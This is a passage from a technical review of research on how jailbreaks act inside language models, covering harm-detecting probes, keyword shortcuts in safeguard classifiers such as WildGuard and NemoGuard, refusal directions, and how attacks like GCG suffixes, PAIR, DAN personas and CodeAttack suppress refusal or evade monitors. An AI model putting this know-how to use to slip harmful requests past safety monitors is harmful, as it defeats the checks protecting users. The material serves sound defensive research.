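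This sensitivity makes thresholds unreliable. The researchers set each probe's threshold to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. At that setting, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests and 15% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. The 26% mostly reflects a calibration error, so it is a poor estimate of the share of requests that the model represents as harmful. An attack can also make activations look benign while the model's behaviour stays harmful, so a low probe score does not prove that a request is harmless.

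Training on many sources reduces the problem but does not remove it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) assembled 18 datasets containing about 105,000 attack and ordinary prompts. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so knowing that a prompt came from one of these 11 is enough to label it. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations with 96.6% accuracy.

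Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from every dataset into both training and testing, with a stricter test that holds out one whole dataset at a time. On Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 under the stricter test. Accuracy also fell by a weighted average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both classes, so the drop was not limited to single-class datasets.

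To find the features responsible, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses an activation as a long list of features that are mostly zero. A classifier gives each feature j a weight wⱼ. Retraining without dataset i gives a new weight, wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾, and the feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ ).

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.3 when a collection of emails is left out of the datasets, its retention is at most 0.15, which suggests that much of its value came from identifying those emails. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were dataset shortcuts. Low retention does not prove that a feature is a shortcut, because the omitted dataset may contain the only examples of a real kind of attack.

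A probe's accuracy also depends on which token it reads. With HarmBench left out of training, the final-layer probe on Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified 43% of HarmBench prompts from the last token of the user's message. A probe on the last formatting token before the answer correctly classified 65%. Two researchers who probe nearby tokens could therefore reach quite different conclusions about the same model.

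### What remains when words cannot give the answer

XSTest allows a fairer test because alarming words appear in both its safe and its unsafe prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on XSTest with four base models. It sorted the prompts into eight groups, each pairing a type of safe prompt with its unsafe counterparts, and always tested the probes on a group absent from training. The probes reached an average AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier.

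Wang and colleagues trained their probes on data that wording could separate, and the probes flagged many of XSTest's safe prompts. Tsatsos's probes, trained on data where wording was much less useful, separated XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts well. The models were related, since two of Wang and colleagues' models were chat versions of base models that Tsatsos used. The activations seem to contain a signal beyond vocabulary that a probe will use when wording is a poor guide to the training labels. This signal is present before safety training, because the base models had received none.

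On OR-Bench, the same probes' scores fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, while the text classifier scored 0.640. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's advantage over the text classifier was only 0.03. At their default thresholds, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes still respond partly to the appearance of harm, although some labels may be wrong because they come from automated moderation.

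*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) makes the stronger claim that hidden states already contain safety information in linearly separable form. Its classifiers for Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 99% on WildJailbreak but 83% and 84% on two other benchmarks. The classifiers have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on one of that model's activations needs about 4,100, so they could learn much more than a linear rule. The 99% score also comes from prompts that language models wrote, and the harmful and benign prompts may differ in style.

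At the other extreme, *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports that the AUROC of probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. A probe with no useful information would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones in at least nine pairings out of ten, so something in the edited text still separated the classes, but in the opposite direction. The result is good evidence that the probes depended on those words, but weaker evidence that the activations contained no other information about harmfulness.

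Tsatsos also tested whether a probe still works after the model is trained further. He applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to a chat version and a reasoning model trained from the same base. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03. If rotation were the only source of error, a 30° turn would leave cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation d′. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation of a newly trained probe. Directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models. A researcher who compares a model before and after adversarial training therefore can't treat a lower cosine similarity between the two directions as proof that training has changed how the model represents harm.

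### Keywords in safeguard models

Developers often place a separate safeguard model in front of a chat model to classify each prompt as safe or harmful. The safeguard can have billions of trainable weights, far more than a probe, but its training data can contain the same correlations. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha et al., 2025) examines WildGuard, a safeguard trained largely on synthetic prompts. In its training data, safe examples tend to be questions and harmful ones commands.

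They ranked words by local mutual information, which for a word w and a label y is

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) ).

Suppose half the training data are safe. If the question mark appears with the safe label at a rate of 0.03, and 90% of its uses are in safe prompts, its score is 0.03 × log 1.8, or about 0.018. A rare word that appears only in safe prompts, at a rate of 0.0003, scores 0.0003 × log 2, or about 0.0002. The measure therefore favors common cues, which affect the training loss most often. The five strongest for the safe label were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can".

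The researchers then built prompts consisting only of words associated with the harmful label. These prompts contain no request, so a safeguard should accept them. WildGuard and NemoGuard, another safeguard, generally rejected more of them as the lists grew longer, which did not happen with lists of random words. The researchers also added words associated with the safe label to 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench. WildGuard wrongly accepted up to 20 of these (3%) and NemoGuard up to 135 (20%). At its usual miss rate on this benchmark, NemoGuard would have accepted about 40. Keywords can therefore change a safeguard's decision, but both safeguards still blocked most of the harmful prompts.

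Differences between benchmarks partly fit the same explanation. Of the prompts that WildGuard flagged as harmful, 98.4% were harmful on XSTest, but only 39.9% were on OR-Bench. Words associated with the safe label make up 29% of XSTest's safe prompts, close to the 33% in WildGuard's training data, but only 15% of OR-Bench's. However, OR-Bench also selects prompts close to the boundary between safe and harmful, which are harder for any classifier. The results on XSTest's harmful prompts are hard to explain by keywords alone, because these prompts contain more of the safe-associated words (36%) than the safe prompts do, and WildGuard still flagged 91.5% of them.

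Tasawong and colleagues tried to subtract the effect of keywords without retraining. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the sentence structure, and subtracted a share of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. At full strength, correcting for harmful-associated words raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but cut recall, the share of harmful prompts caught, from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-associated words had the opposite effect. This kind of trade-off would be expected, since a shuffled prompt still contains words that are legitimate evidence about its subject.

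These tests change the input and observe the verdict, so they can't locate the shortcut inside the classifier. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) does so for GCG suffixes in four classifiers from the BERT family, language models widely used for labelling text. It uses patching, which swaps activations between two runs of a model to find which ones change the output. Suffixes from independent searches acted through the same small set of neurons in the early layers, which suggests that the searches exploit a weakness already present in the classifier. Much larger safeguards had the same weakness. These shortcuts make a harmful prompt look safe, whereas the suspected shortcut in R2D2 makes any prompt with a suffix look harmful.

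### Controls for a claim about activations

A claim that a probe detects harmful intent in an adversarially trained model, whatever the disguise, needs to be tested on harmful and harmless prompts with matched topics. Their words and sentence forms should also match as far as possible, as in the same-vocabulary pairs that *The Illusion of Intent* proposes. A text-only classifier, trained and tested on the same prompts as the probe, shows how much of the probe's score the remaining differences in wording can explain. The audit's comparison of two harmless collections takes little extra work and should give an AUROC close to 0.5.

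Harmless prompts have to appear in attack form, because otherwise a probe can reach an AUROC of 1.0 by detecting suffixes. Researchers should compare plain requests for pancake recipes with ones that carry a suffix, a persona or a cipher. A probe for intent should give an AUROC near 0.5 on this comparison, and a result of 0.9 would mean that it responds strongly to the disguise.

Random splits are not enough to test generalisation, because they put suffixes from the same search method into both training and test data. Training data should exclude all attack families used for testing, along with the datasets they came from. Otherwise, a probe trained on personas from one collection may recognise another persona from that collection by its style.

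All of these checks measure correlation, so researchers need an intervention to find out whether the model uses the information the probe detects. They can ablate the probe's direction and measure whether the model starts to answer harmful requests. To rule out general damage as the cause, they can repeat the test with unrelated directions, removing a component of similar size. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tsatsos ran such a test, so their results show what a classifier can extract from activations but not what makes a model refuse.

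## Whether different jailbreaks share an internal direction

R2D2, which was trained only against GCG suffixes, resists other suffixes found by search but often fails against PAIR and TAP, which reword the request. This may be because suffixes and rewordings work through different mechanisms inside the model, so training against one doesn't protect against the other. Several research groups have compared how families of attacks change a model's activations, and they disagree on whether the attacks share one mechanism or use many.

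### Measuring what a jailbreak changes

To compute a jailbreak direction, researchers run the same harmful requests through a model with and without the jailbreak and average the difference. Let a(x) be the activation at the last token of the instruction for request x, and let j(x) be the same request after jailbreak j. Over a set D of requests, the direction is

v_j = (1/|D|) · Σ [ a(j(x)) − a(x) ].

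Both runs contain the same request, so subtracting one run's activations from the other's removes much of the information about the request's topic and leaves the effect of the jailbreak.

Take a model with three-dimensional activations that refuses whenever the first number is above 4, and let lemon cake again stand in for something dangerous. Two requests for it give these invented activations:

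| Form of the request | Activations | Mean | Jailbreak direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (7, 1, 1) and (5, 1, 1) | (6, 1, 1) | |
| Pastry-chef persona | (2, 6, 1) and (2, 4, 1) | (2, 5, 1) | (−4, 4, 0) |
| Jumbled suffix | (3, 1, 5) and (1, 1, 5) | (2, 1, 5) | (−4, 0, 4) |

Both jailbreaks lower the first number by 4, and each leaves a trace of its own in another place.

Researchers often begin by plotting the individual differences to see whether they cluster by family. They usually use principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions along which the data vary most. PCA first subtracts the overall mean, here (−4, 2, 2), which turns the two jailbreak directions into (0, 2, −2) and (0, −2, 2). These are exact opposites because subtracting the mean removed the part the two directions share. Jailbreaks can therefore cluster by family even if they share a common mechanism.

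The cosine similarity between these two directions is 16/32 = 0.5. When two directions have equal length and their separate parts are at right angles, the cosine equals the fraction of their squared length that they share, so these two share half. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude.

The strongest test is to subtract one family's direction while the model processes another family's attack. Subtracting the persona direction from the suffixed request gives (2, 1, 5) − (−4, 4, 0) = (6, −3, 5), and the model refuses again. But if a plain pancake request sits at (2, 1, 1), the same subtraction moves it to (6, −3, 1), and the model refuses that too. If the test uses only harmful requests, we can't tell whether the subtraction undid the attack or would make the model refuse any request.

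### Blocking one family's attacks with another's direction

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) applied all three methods to Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. They combined 352 harmful requests with 25 types of jailbreak, including personas, rules that forbid apologies, requests split into pieces, and GCG suffixes. Their main analysis kept only the types that worked, 12 to 14 per model.

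The activation differences clustered by jailbreak type. Even the GCG prompts formed a cluster, although each had a different meaningless suffix. All the jailbreak directions had positive cosine similarities with each other, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for jailbreaks that ask for a Wikipedia article were slightly less similar to the rest.

For the steering test, Ball and colleagues took 20 successful attacks of each type that had played no part in computing the directions. They rescaled every direction to the same length and subtracted it at every token. As a control, they did the same with a random vector. Since every attack had worked beforehand, the starting success rate was 100%. A selection of the results shows how many still worked:

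| Direction subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Rules against apologising | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Amoral persona (AIM) | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Evil confidant persona | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 10.7% |
| Request hidden among other tasks | 1.9% | 13.9% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Wikipedia article with a title | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
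| Random vector | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

Each figure is an average over 12 to 14 attack types, only one of which is the direction's own. The most surprising result is in the GCG row, where a direction computed from gibberish stopped every persona, fiction and formatting attack in the test. Which directions worked less well depended on the model, but even the weakest did far better than a random vector. Part of the random vector's effect came from damaging the answers. On Qwen, it reduced AIM's success to 30% by cutting answers short, while the jailbreak directions mostly produced proper refusals.

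With a jailbreak direction added, the models gave harmful answers to 27% to 93% of the test requests, compared with 0% to 19% with the random vector. The directions therefore contain much of what makes the attacks succeed.

It is less clear whether that shared part is specific to jailbreaks. The steering test used only successful attacks on harmful requests, so it has the pancake problem. The shared part could also partly reflect how a model processes any long prompt full of rules. Some of the 25 types are good controls for this, such as a version of the rules against apologising that invites apologies and disclaimers instead. If the direction for that version were as similar to the jailbreak directions as they are to one another, much of the similarity would come from format. The main analysis left such types out because they don't work as jailbreaks.

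Ball and colleagues then looked for the common mechanism in the model's representation of harm. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the same words and structure, and used the difference in mean activations between the two sets as a harmfulness direction. This comparison is tighter than most because it limits the differences in phrasing that mislead probes. Successful jailbreaks reduced the activations' cosine similarity with this direction at the end of the instruction. The reduction was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

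How much a jailbreak reduced the model's perception of harm did not track how often it worked. Hiding the request among poetry-writing tasks produced one of the largest reductions, but worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. The evil confidant jailbreak produced a much smaller reduction in Qwen 14B, but worked on 97% of requests. Ball and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks may not work only by reducing perception of harm. Adding their harmfulness direction also made models refuse harmless questions, so the direction may represent refusal as well as harm.

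### Attacks that act like ablation

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) claim more specifically that most attacks succeed by removing the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did by hand. They ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks on HarmBench's 400 requests, against Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. For each attack, they computed the average shift in activations across the prompts that succeeded.

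In all but the earliest layers, the shifts from all four attacks pointed largely opposite to the refusal direction. The cosines were well above a baseline from random splits of the harmful and harmless prompts. This baseline is fairer than a random vector because activations from real text tend to vary much more along some directions than others.

They then tested whether the attacks depended on this shift. For an attacked prompt with activation h, they computed

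h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂ + r̄,

where r̂ is the unit refusal direction and r̄ is the average component along it for the same requests without the attack. In the three-number example, with the first number as the refusal component, the suffixed request (2, 1, 5) becomes (6, 1, 5). The trace of the suffix stays where it was, and only the refusal component returns to its original level. The success rates of all four attacks fell dramatically in all three models, and Yu and colleagues saw no loss in the quality of the generated text.

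The restoration experiment is better evidence of a shared step than subtracting a whole jailbreak direction, because it changes only one component, by roughly the amount the attack had removed. Two doubts remain. First, Yu and colleagues computed the refusal direction from requests that models mostly refuse and requests they mostly answer, then selected attacks that the models had answered. If refusal depends on that direction, a successful attack almost has to end up on the answering side of it, however it gets there. Second, the harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, which differ in wording as well as harm. An attack that turns a short command into a long story could therefore shift along the direction simply because its style no longer resembles AdvBench's. Style is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because restoring the component brought back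 refusals, which a style signal should not do by itself.

Four attacks are also a small basis for claiming a "universal mechanism", as the paper's abstract does. Elsewhere, Yu and colleagues limit the claim to most existing attacks, which fits their evidence better.

### Predicting which attacks will work

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that different jailbreaks work through separate mechanisms. The paper applies 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests to build a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts, then trains probes to predict from the prompt's activations whether an attempt will succeed.

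An early version of the paper, by Kirch, Field and Casper, gives the most detailed results for Gemma 7B. The probes read the last token of the instruction at layer 17 of 28. When every jailbreak method appeared in both the training and the test data, a linear probe was right 93% of the time and a small neural network 87%. The researchers then left each of the nine most successful methods out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on it. The linear probe averaged 64% accuracy on the missing method and the network 59%, where guessing would give 50%. The probes did worse than guessing on some methods.

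The later version covers five models and holds out ten jailbreak methods. Probe accuracy on known methods was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. Mean accuracy on held-out methods was typically under 70%. The exception was Ministral 8B, where all types of probe transferred consistently better. Kirch and colleagues describe that model as having no explicit safety fine-tuning.

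Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of the prompt. The drop in probe accuracy overstates the difference between methods because their success rates vary so much. On Gemma 7B, a prompt with five fake examples of compliant dialogue worked 83% of the time and the AIM jailbreak 66%, while the median method worked 4%. The researchers balanced successes and failures across the whole training set but not within each method, so a probe could do well by recognising the method and predicting its usual outcome.

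The Gemma test set had 440 prompts, a fifth of the data, which implies about 1,100 successes and as many failures. If the failures were a random sample, a rule based only on the method behind each prompt would be right roughly 78% of the time. The linear probe was right 93% of the time, so it did learn something about success within methods. But the held-out tests balanced successes and failures within the method left out of training, where a rule based on the method alone scores 50%. Part of the probe's fall from 93% to 64% therefore comes from losing the method as a cue.

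As with probes for harm, a misplaced threshold could explain more of the drop in accuracy. Suppose failed suffix attacks score 1 on some probe and successful ones score 3, while failed personas score 5 and successful ones score 7. A threshold of 2, set on suffixes alone, would label every persona a success and get only half of them right, even though the same direction perfectly separates successes from failures within each family. Such shifts are plausible because activations cluster by attack family. But they can't explain accuracy clearly below 50%, which requires the feature associated with success in other families to be associated with failure in the new one.

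Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out universal features, by which they mean features simple enough for current probes to find.

### A broader measurement with 40 methods

*MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger audit that avoids some of these problems. It ran 40 attack methods against five open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and collected 100,000 pairs of activations, one with the attack and one without. Twenty-five of the methods are jailbreaks, carried out in one prompt or over a conversation. The others hide instructions in outside documents, poison databases or plant backdoors.

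Guo and colleagues distinguish whether a model is reading an attack from whether that attack will work. To test the first, they trained a detector on the model's activations with one attack method left out. The detector separated that method's prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993, and caught 81.1% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.70%. When they left out a whole category of five methods, the share caught fell only to 78.1%.

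With every combination of attack and model weighted equally, the classifier predicted attack success barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.512. To catch 95% of successful attacks, it would also have to flag 89.6% of the failed ones. Pooling all the records raised the AUROC to 0.656, because the classifier could learn which combinations usually succeed. The same effect probably inflates the accuracy of Kirch and colleagues' probes on known methods. Misplaced thresholds can't explain the 0.512, since AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. However, the success labels mix quite different outcomes. A poisoned database succeeds by corrupting an answer, with no refusal to get past, so averaging could hide a signal common to jailbreaks.

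The near-perfect detection of unseen attacks may not reflect a shared mechanism, because a classifier that saw only short sequences of text caught 92.7% of attacks by held-out methods on average, more than the activation detector. The text classifier failed completely on its worst method, while the activation detector caught at least half of the attacks by every method. Most of the attacks in the audit are evidently recognisable from their wording, so much of what the activations share could reflect attack artifacts. A model that learned to refuse based on that signal would resist many unseen attack families without detecting the intent of any request.

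The audit also found differences between families. A simple classifier put 82.5% of held-out methods in the right one of eight categories, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Its inputs were eight numbers that describe how far an attack moves the activations at different depths. These numbers measure the size of the movement but not its direction, so they can't show whether two families move the activations in the same direction.

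### Whether the findings conflict

Ball, Yu and Kirch and their colleagues all read the activations at the end of the instruction, and Kirch and colleagues' layer 17 of 28 is no earlier, relative to the model's depth, than the middle layers that Ball and colleagues used. These similarities make it harder to reconcile the results by saying that Yu and colleagues measured a shared effect near the output, while Kirch and colleagues measured the features of the prompt that cause it. Several causes can still converge on one effect, as the persona and the suffix do in the worked example.

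The studies differ more in what they compare. Ball and Yu compare requests with and without an attack, while Kirch compares attacks that work with attacks that don't. An attack could push every request far along the shared direction, and its success could then depend on small differences specific to the method.

A probe can also miss a signal that different attacks share. Suppose that strong personas give activations of (2, 5, 1) and succeed, while weak ones give (5, 2, 1) and fail. Either the first or the second number predicts success perfectly. Suppose also that only the first predicts success for suffix attacks. A probe trained on personas could just as easily rely on the second, and it would then fail to transfer. A direct test would project attacked prompts on the refusal direction and check, within each attack family, how well this projection ranks successes above failures. A high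 AUROC in every family would mean that the probes missed a common final step, and a low one would be strong evidence against Yu and colleagues' account.

Evidence from individual model components supports different routes. He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*, studied seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. In each model they identified the attention head that contributes most to words of refusal on harmful requests, and the head that contributes most to words of agreement on harmless ones. They scaled each head's contribution so that 1 is its normal level on the prompts that activate it. For Llama 2 7B, some of the results are:

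| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| GPTFuzz (evolved prompts) | 0.07 | 0.28 |

He and colleagues report that jailbreaks generally suppress refusal components and strengthen agreement components, but their results vary by attack and model. DeepInception does both. GCG and PAIR leave the refusal head at full strength and turn on the agreement head, while GPTFuzz does nearly the reverse. In Vicuna 7B, however, GPTFuzz leaves the refusal head fully active.

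The GCG row seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that GCG lowers the refusal component. Both results can hold if other heads cause the drop, or if the stronger push towards agreement counts as movement along the refusal direction. That direction is the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so it also includes whatever rises on harmless ones. A single "refusal direction" may therefore combine a signal for refusing with a signal for agreeing, and attacks that weaken the first or strengthen the second would appear to share a mechanism.

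### Similar models fail on the same jailbreaks

How an attack leads to a high-risk opening also depends on the model. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares the likely openings of a model's answer before and after nine kinds of attack. In Gemma 4, when the most likely opening under attack was high-risk, 75.6% of the time it was not among the openings measured for the plain request. In Qwen 3.8, 56.7% of such openings were already among the candidates but became risky only in the context of the attack. Gemma 3 was more mixed, and in 18.8% of its cases the risk was present before the attack. The paper presents these as observable patterns, not causes. The percentages pool all nine attacks, so they don't show whether attack families differ.

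If mechanisms vary between models, similar models should be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this on 20 open-weight models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The study applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model, and measured how well a prompt's average strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another.

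They measured similarity using only harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 ordinary instructions, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbours they share divided by the number found in either. If one model has neighbours {A, B, C} and another has {B, C, D}, the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5.

No pair of highly similar models showed weak jailbreak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more strongly correlated among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Similar models often come from the same developer and may share safety training, so we can't tell from the correlation alone which similarity matters.

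Angell and colleagues tested distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's answers. They trained a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and on the student's own refusals of harmful ones, so the student never saw how the teacher handled a harmful request. In one pair, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 14B, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the number of neighbours the models shared for each prompt rose from about 44 out of 100 to about 59. After this training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher in all three pairs they tried. How a model represents ordinary text therefore seems to affect which jailbreaks work on it, apart from its safety training. Consistent with this, Chang and colleagues found that repeating pretraining changed their models' weaknesses far more than repeating safety training did.

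Ball and colleagues studied a different kind of sharing. Two models may share a weakness to personas, and each may also have an unrelated weakness to suffixes.

### Why one family need not teach another

Suppose a developer adversarially trains the three-number model from the worked example on suffix attacks until it refuses them. The model could learn to add 4 to the first number whenever the third is high. The suffixed request would then move from (2, 1, 5) to (6, 1, 5), and the model would refuse it. The persona attack would stay at (2, 5, 1) and still work, because its third number is low. Both attacks cause the same loss of the refusal signal, but this training would prevent only the loss caused by suffixes. Such a repair would produce uneven results like R2D2's. The added rule is also an artifact shortcut, because it would move a suffixed pancake request from (2, 1, 5) to (6, 1, 5)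 as well, and the model would refuse a harmless request.

A developer could instead target the shared step by training the model to refuse even when its refusal component is low. Yu and colleagues based their training method, ReFAT, on this idea. It needs no examples from any attack family, so it gives the model no suffixes or personas to detect. AttentionSwitch can only rescale the outputs of existing attention heads, so its broad protection is also easier to explain if many attack families act through the same step.

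Defending a single point in the model has two risks. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal with little effect on each other, so an attacker may be able to use another direction if one is defended. A model that refuses more readily at the final step may also refuse harmless requests, such as one for a pancake recipe.

Nearly all of these measurements come from ordinary chat models, and adversarial training could change the directions. Recomputing the directions for R2D2 and Zephyr would help show which repair GCG training makes. If R2D2 learned a rule about suffixes, a GCG suffix should no longer lower R2D2's refusal component, but a PAIR rewording should lower it about as much as in Zephyr. If the training strengthened the shared step, both attacks should affect that step much less.

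## Whether a model still registers harm when a jailbreak succeeds

In many measurements so far, a successful jailbreak lowers the refusal signal. Since that signal usually reflects both harm recognition and refusal, a drop could mean that the model no longer recognizes the request as harmful, or that it still does but fails to refuse. Fixing the first problem requires the model to learn what disguised requests ask for, while fixing the second only requires it to act on the harm it already recognizes.

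### Harm at one token, refusal at another

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations in Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last chat-template token after it.

Without these template tokens, refusals of AdvBench requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3, and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The model has already read the whole request when it reaches these tokens, so it seems to do something there other than read the request.

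To separate harm from refusal, Zhao and colleagues looked at the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests that they answered and harmless ones that they refused. At each position and layer, they averaged the activations of correctly refused harmful requests (μ_harmful) and correctly answered harmless ones (μ_harmless). They then scored each mistake, with activation h, by

s(h) = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless).

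A request with cosines of 0.7 and 0.4 scores 0.3, which places it with the harmful group. At the last instruction token, the requests that the model handled wrongly mostly grouped by whether they were harmful, so harmful requests that it had answered still scored as harmful. At the last template token, the wrongly handled requests grouped by whether the model had refused them.

The difference between the two averages at the instruction token gives a harmfulness direction, and the same calculation at the template token gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between these directions was only about 0.1. Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction, added at its best layer, led to refusals of 94% of these requests, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction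 caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

Since either direction can produce a refusal, Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two should produce different answers. After each request, they asked the model whether that request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the answer should change from "No" to "Certainly" if a direction makes the model treat the request as harmful, but stay "No" if it only makes the model refuse.

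In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests switched answers to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests switched them to "No". Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests generally left the answer at "No", and subtracting it from harmful requests did not make the model call them harmless. The other two models behaved similarly, although the researchers had to reword the question for some models.

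The comparison is flawed because Zhao and colleagues added the two directions to different sets of tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every token, including the question and the template, where it could have acted directly on the choice between "Certainly" and "No". The result for the harmfulness direction doesn't depend on this comparison. Adding that direction changed the model's answer about harm to "Certainly", which a push towards refusal should have made less likely.

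### Which jailbreaks leave the harm score in place

Zhao and colleagues then averaged the score s over all layers for three kinds of jailbreak. GCG suffixes and persona templates generally made the refusal score negative, while the harm score often stayed positive. Persuasion, which rewrites the request as a reasoned appeal, sometimes made the harm score negative as well.

They also used the harm score as a detector, called Latent Guard, that flags a request when the score is positive. Its accuracy on requests that got past the model is the share in which the harm signal survived by this measure:

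| Harmful requests that the model answered | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a GCG suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| In a persona template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Rewritten persuasively | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Plain, with no jailbreak | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

Suffixes almost never removed the signal, while persuasion removed it in a quarter to more than half of the cases. The signal can also be missing without a disguise. In the last row, more than 40% of the plain harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen2 answered had harm scores on the harmless side of zero. These shares are approximate because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, zero may not be the right threshold.

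### Three attacks with three signatures

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used the same two token positions to compare three further attacks on Llama 3.1 8B: DAN ("do anything now"), a persona attack; PAIR, which rewords the request; and CodeAttack, which hides it in a code-completion task. They fitted the directions on 300 harmful AdvBench requests and 300 harmless UltraChat prompts, then projected successful jailbreaks onto them at layer 27, where the two directions are nearly at right angles.

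The researchers also measured harm during the answer, using a separate direction they computed by contrasting the first 32 tokens of harmful answers with those of harmless ones.

| Attack | Harm signal at the end of the request | Refusal signal at the end of the prompt | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | High | High | High |
| DAN | High | Suppressed | High |
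| PAIR | Below zero | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Close to harmless requests | Close to harmless requests | Moderate |

If this pattern is right, no single fix at the end of the prompt would stop all three attacks. A developer could stop DAN by training the model to refuse whenever the harm signal is high, but this would miss PAIR, which produces a lower harm signal than a harmless request does. Strengthening the refusal signal would not obviously stop PAIR either, because the model answers even though that signal is already active, so something else must be overriding it. *JailbreakScope* found a possible cause in Llama 2 7B, where PAIR left the main refusal head at full strength but also activated the main agreement head.

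CodeAttack is harder still because its prompts sit among the harmless ones on both signals. A rule that used only these signals to refuse CodeAttack would also refuse harmless requests such as the pancake recipe. The model would first have to represent the content of the hidden request before the signals could separate the two. Consistent with this, Chua and colleagues' training method, which ties the two signals together, helped least against CodeAttack.

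It might also be possible to intervene during the answer, when the signal is high for DAN and PAIR and at least present for CodeAttack. But the signal may only reflect the model's ability to tell dangerous text from ordinary text while writing it. The researchers also plotted each category at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the signals look stronger than they would at a fixed position.

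The results for Qwen2.5 7B are less clear. CodeAttack again overlapped with harmless requests, but the paper describes DAN and PAIR as having moderate to high projections on both directions. This is hard to reconcile with its statement elsewhere that PAIR's harm projection is negative in both models. The PAIR result also conflicts with Yu and colleagues' finding that PAIR shifts activations away from refusal in Llama 3 8B. They used a closely related model but averaged the shift differently, so the disagreement may come from the choice of layer or baseline. Until someone resolves it, there is more reason to trust the DAN and CodeAttack rows than the PAIR row.

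### Heads that attacks suppress and heads that stay active

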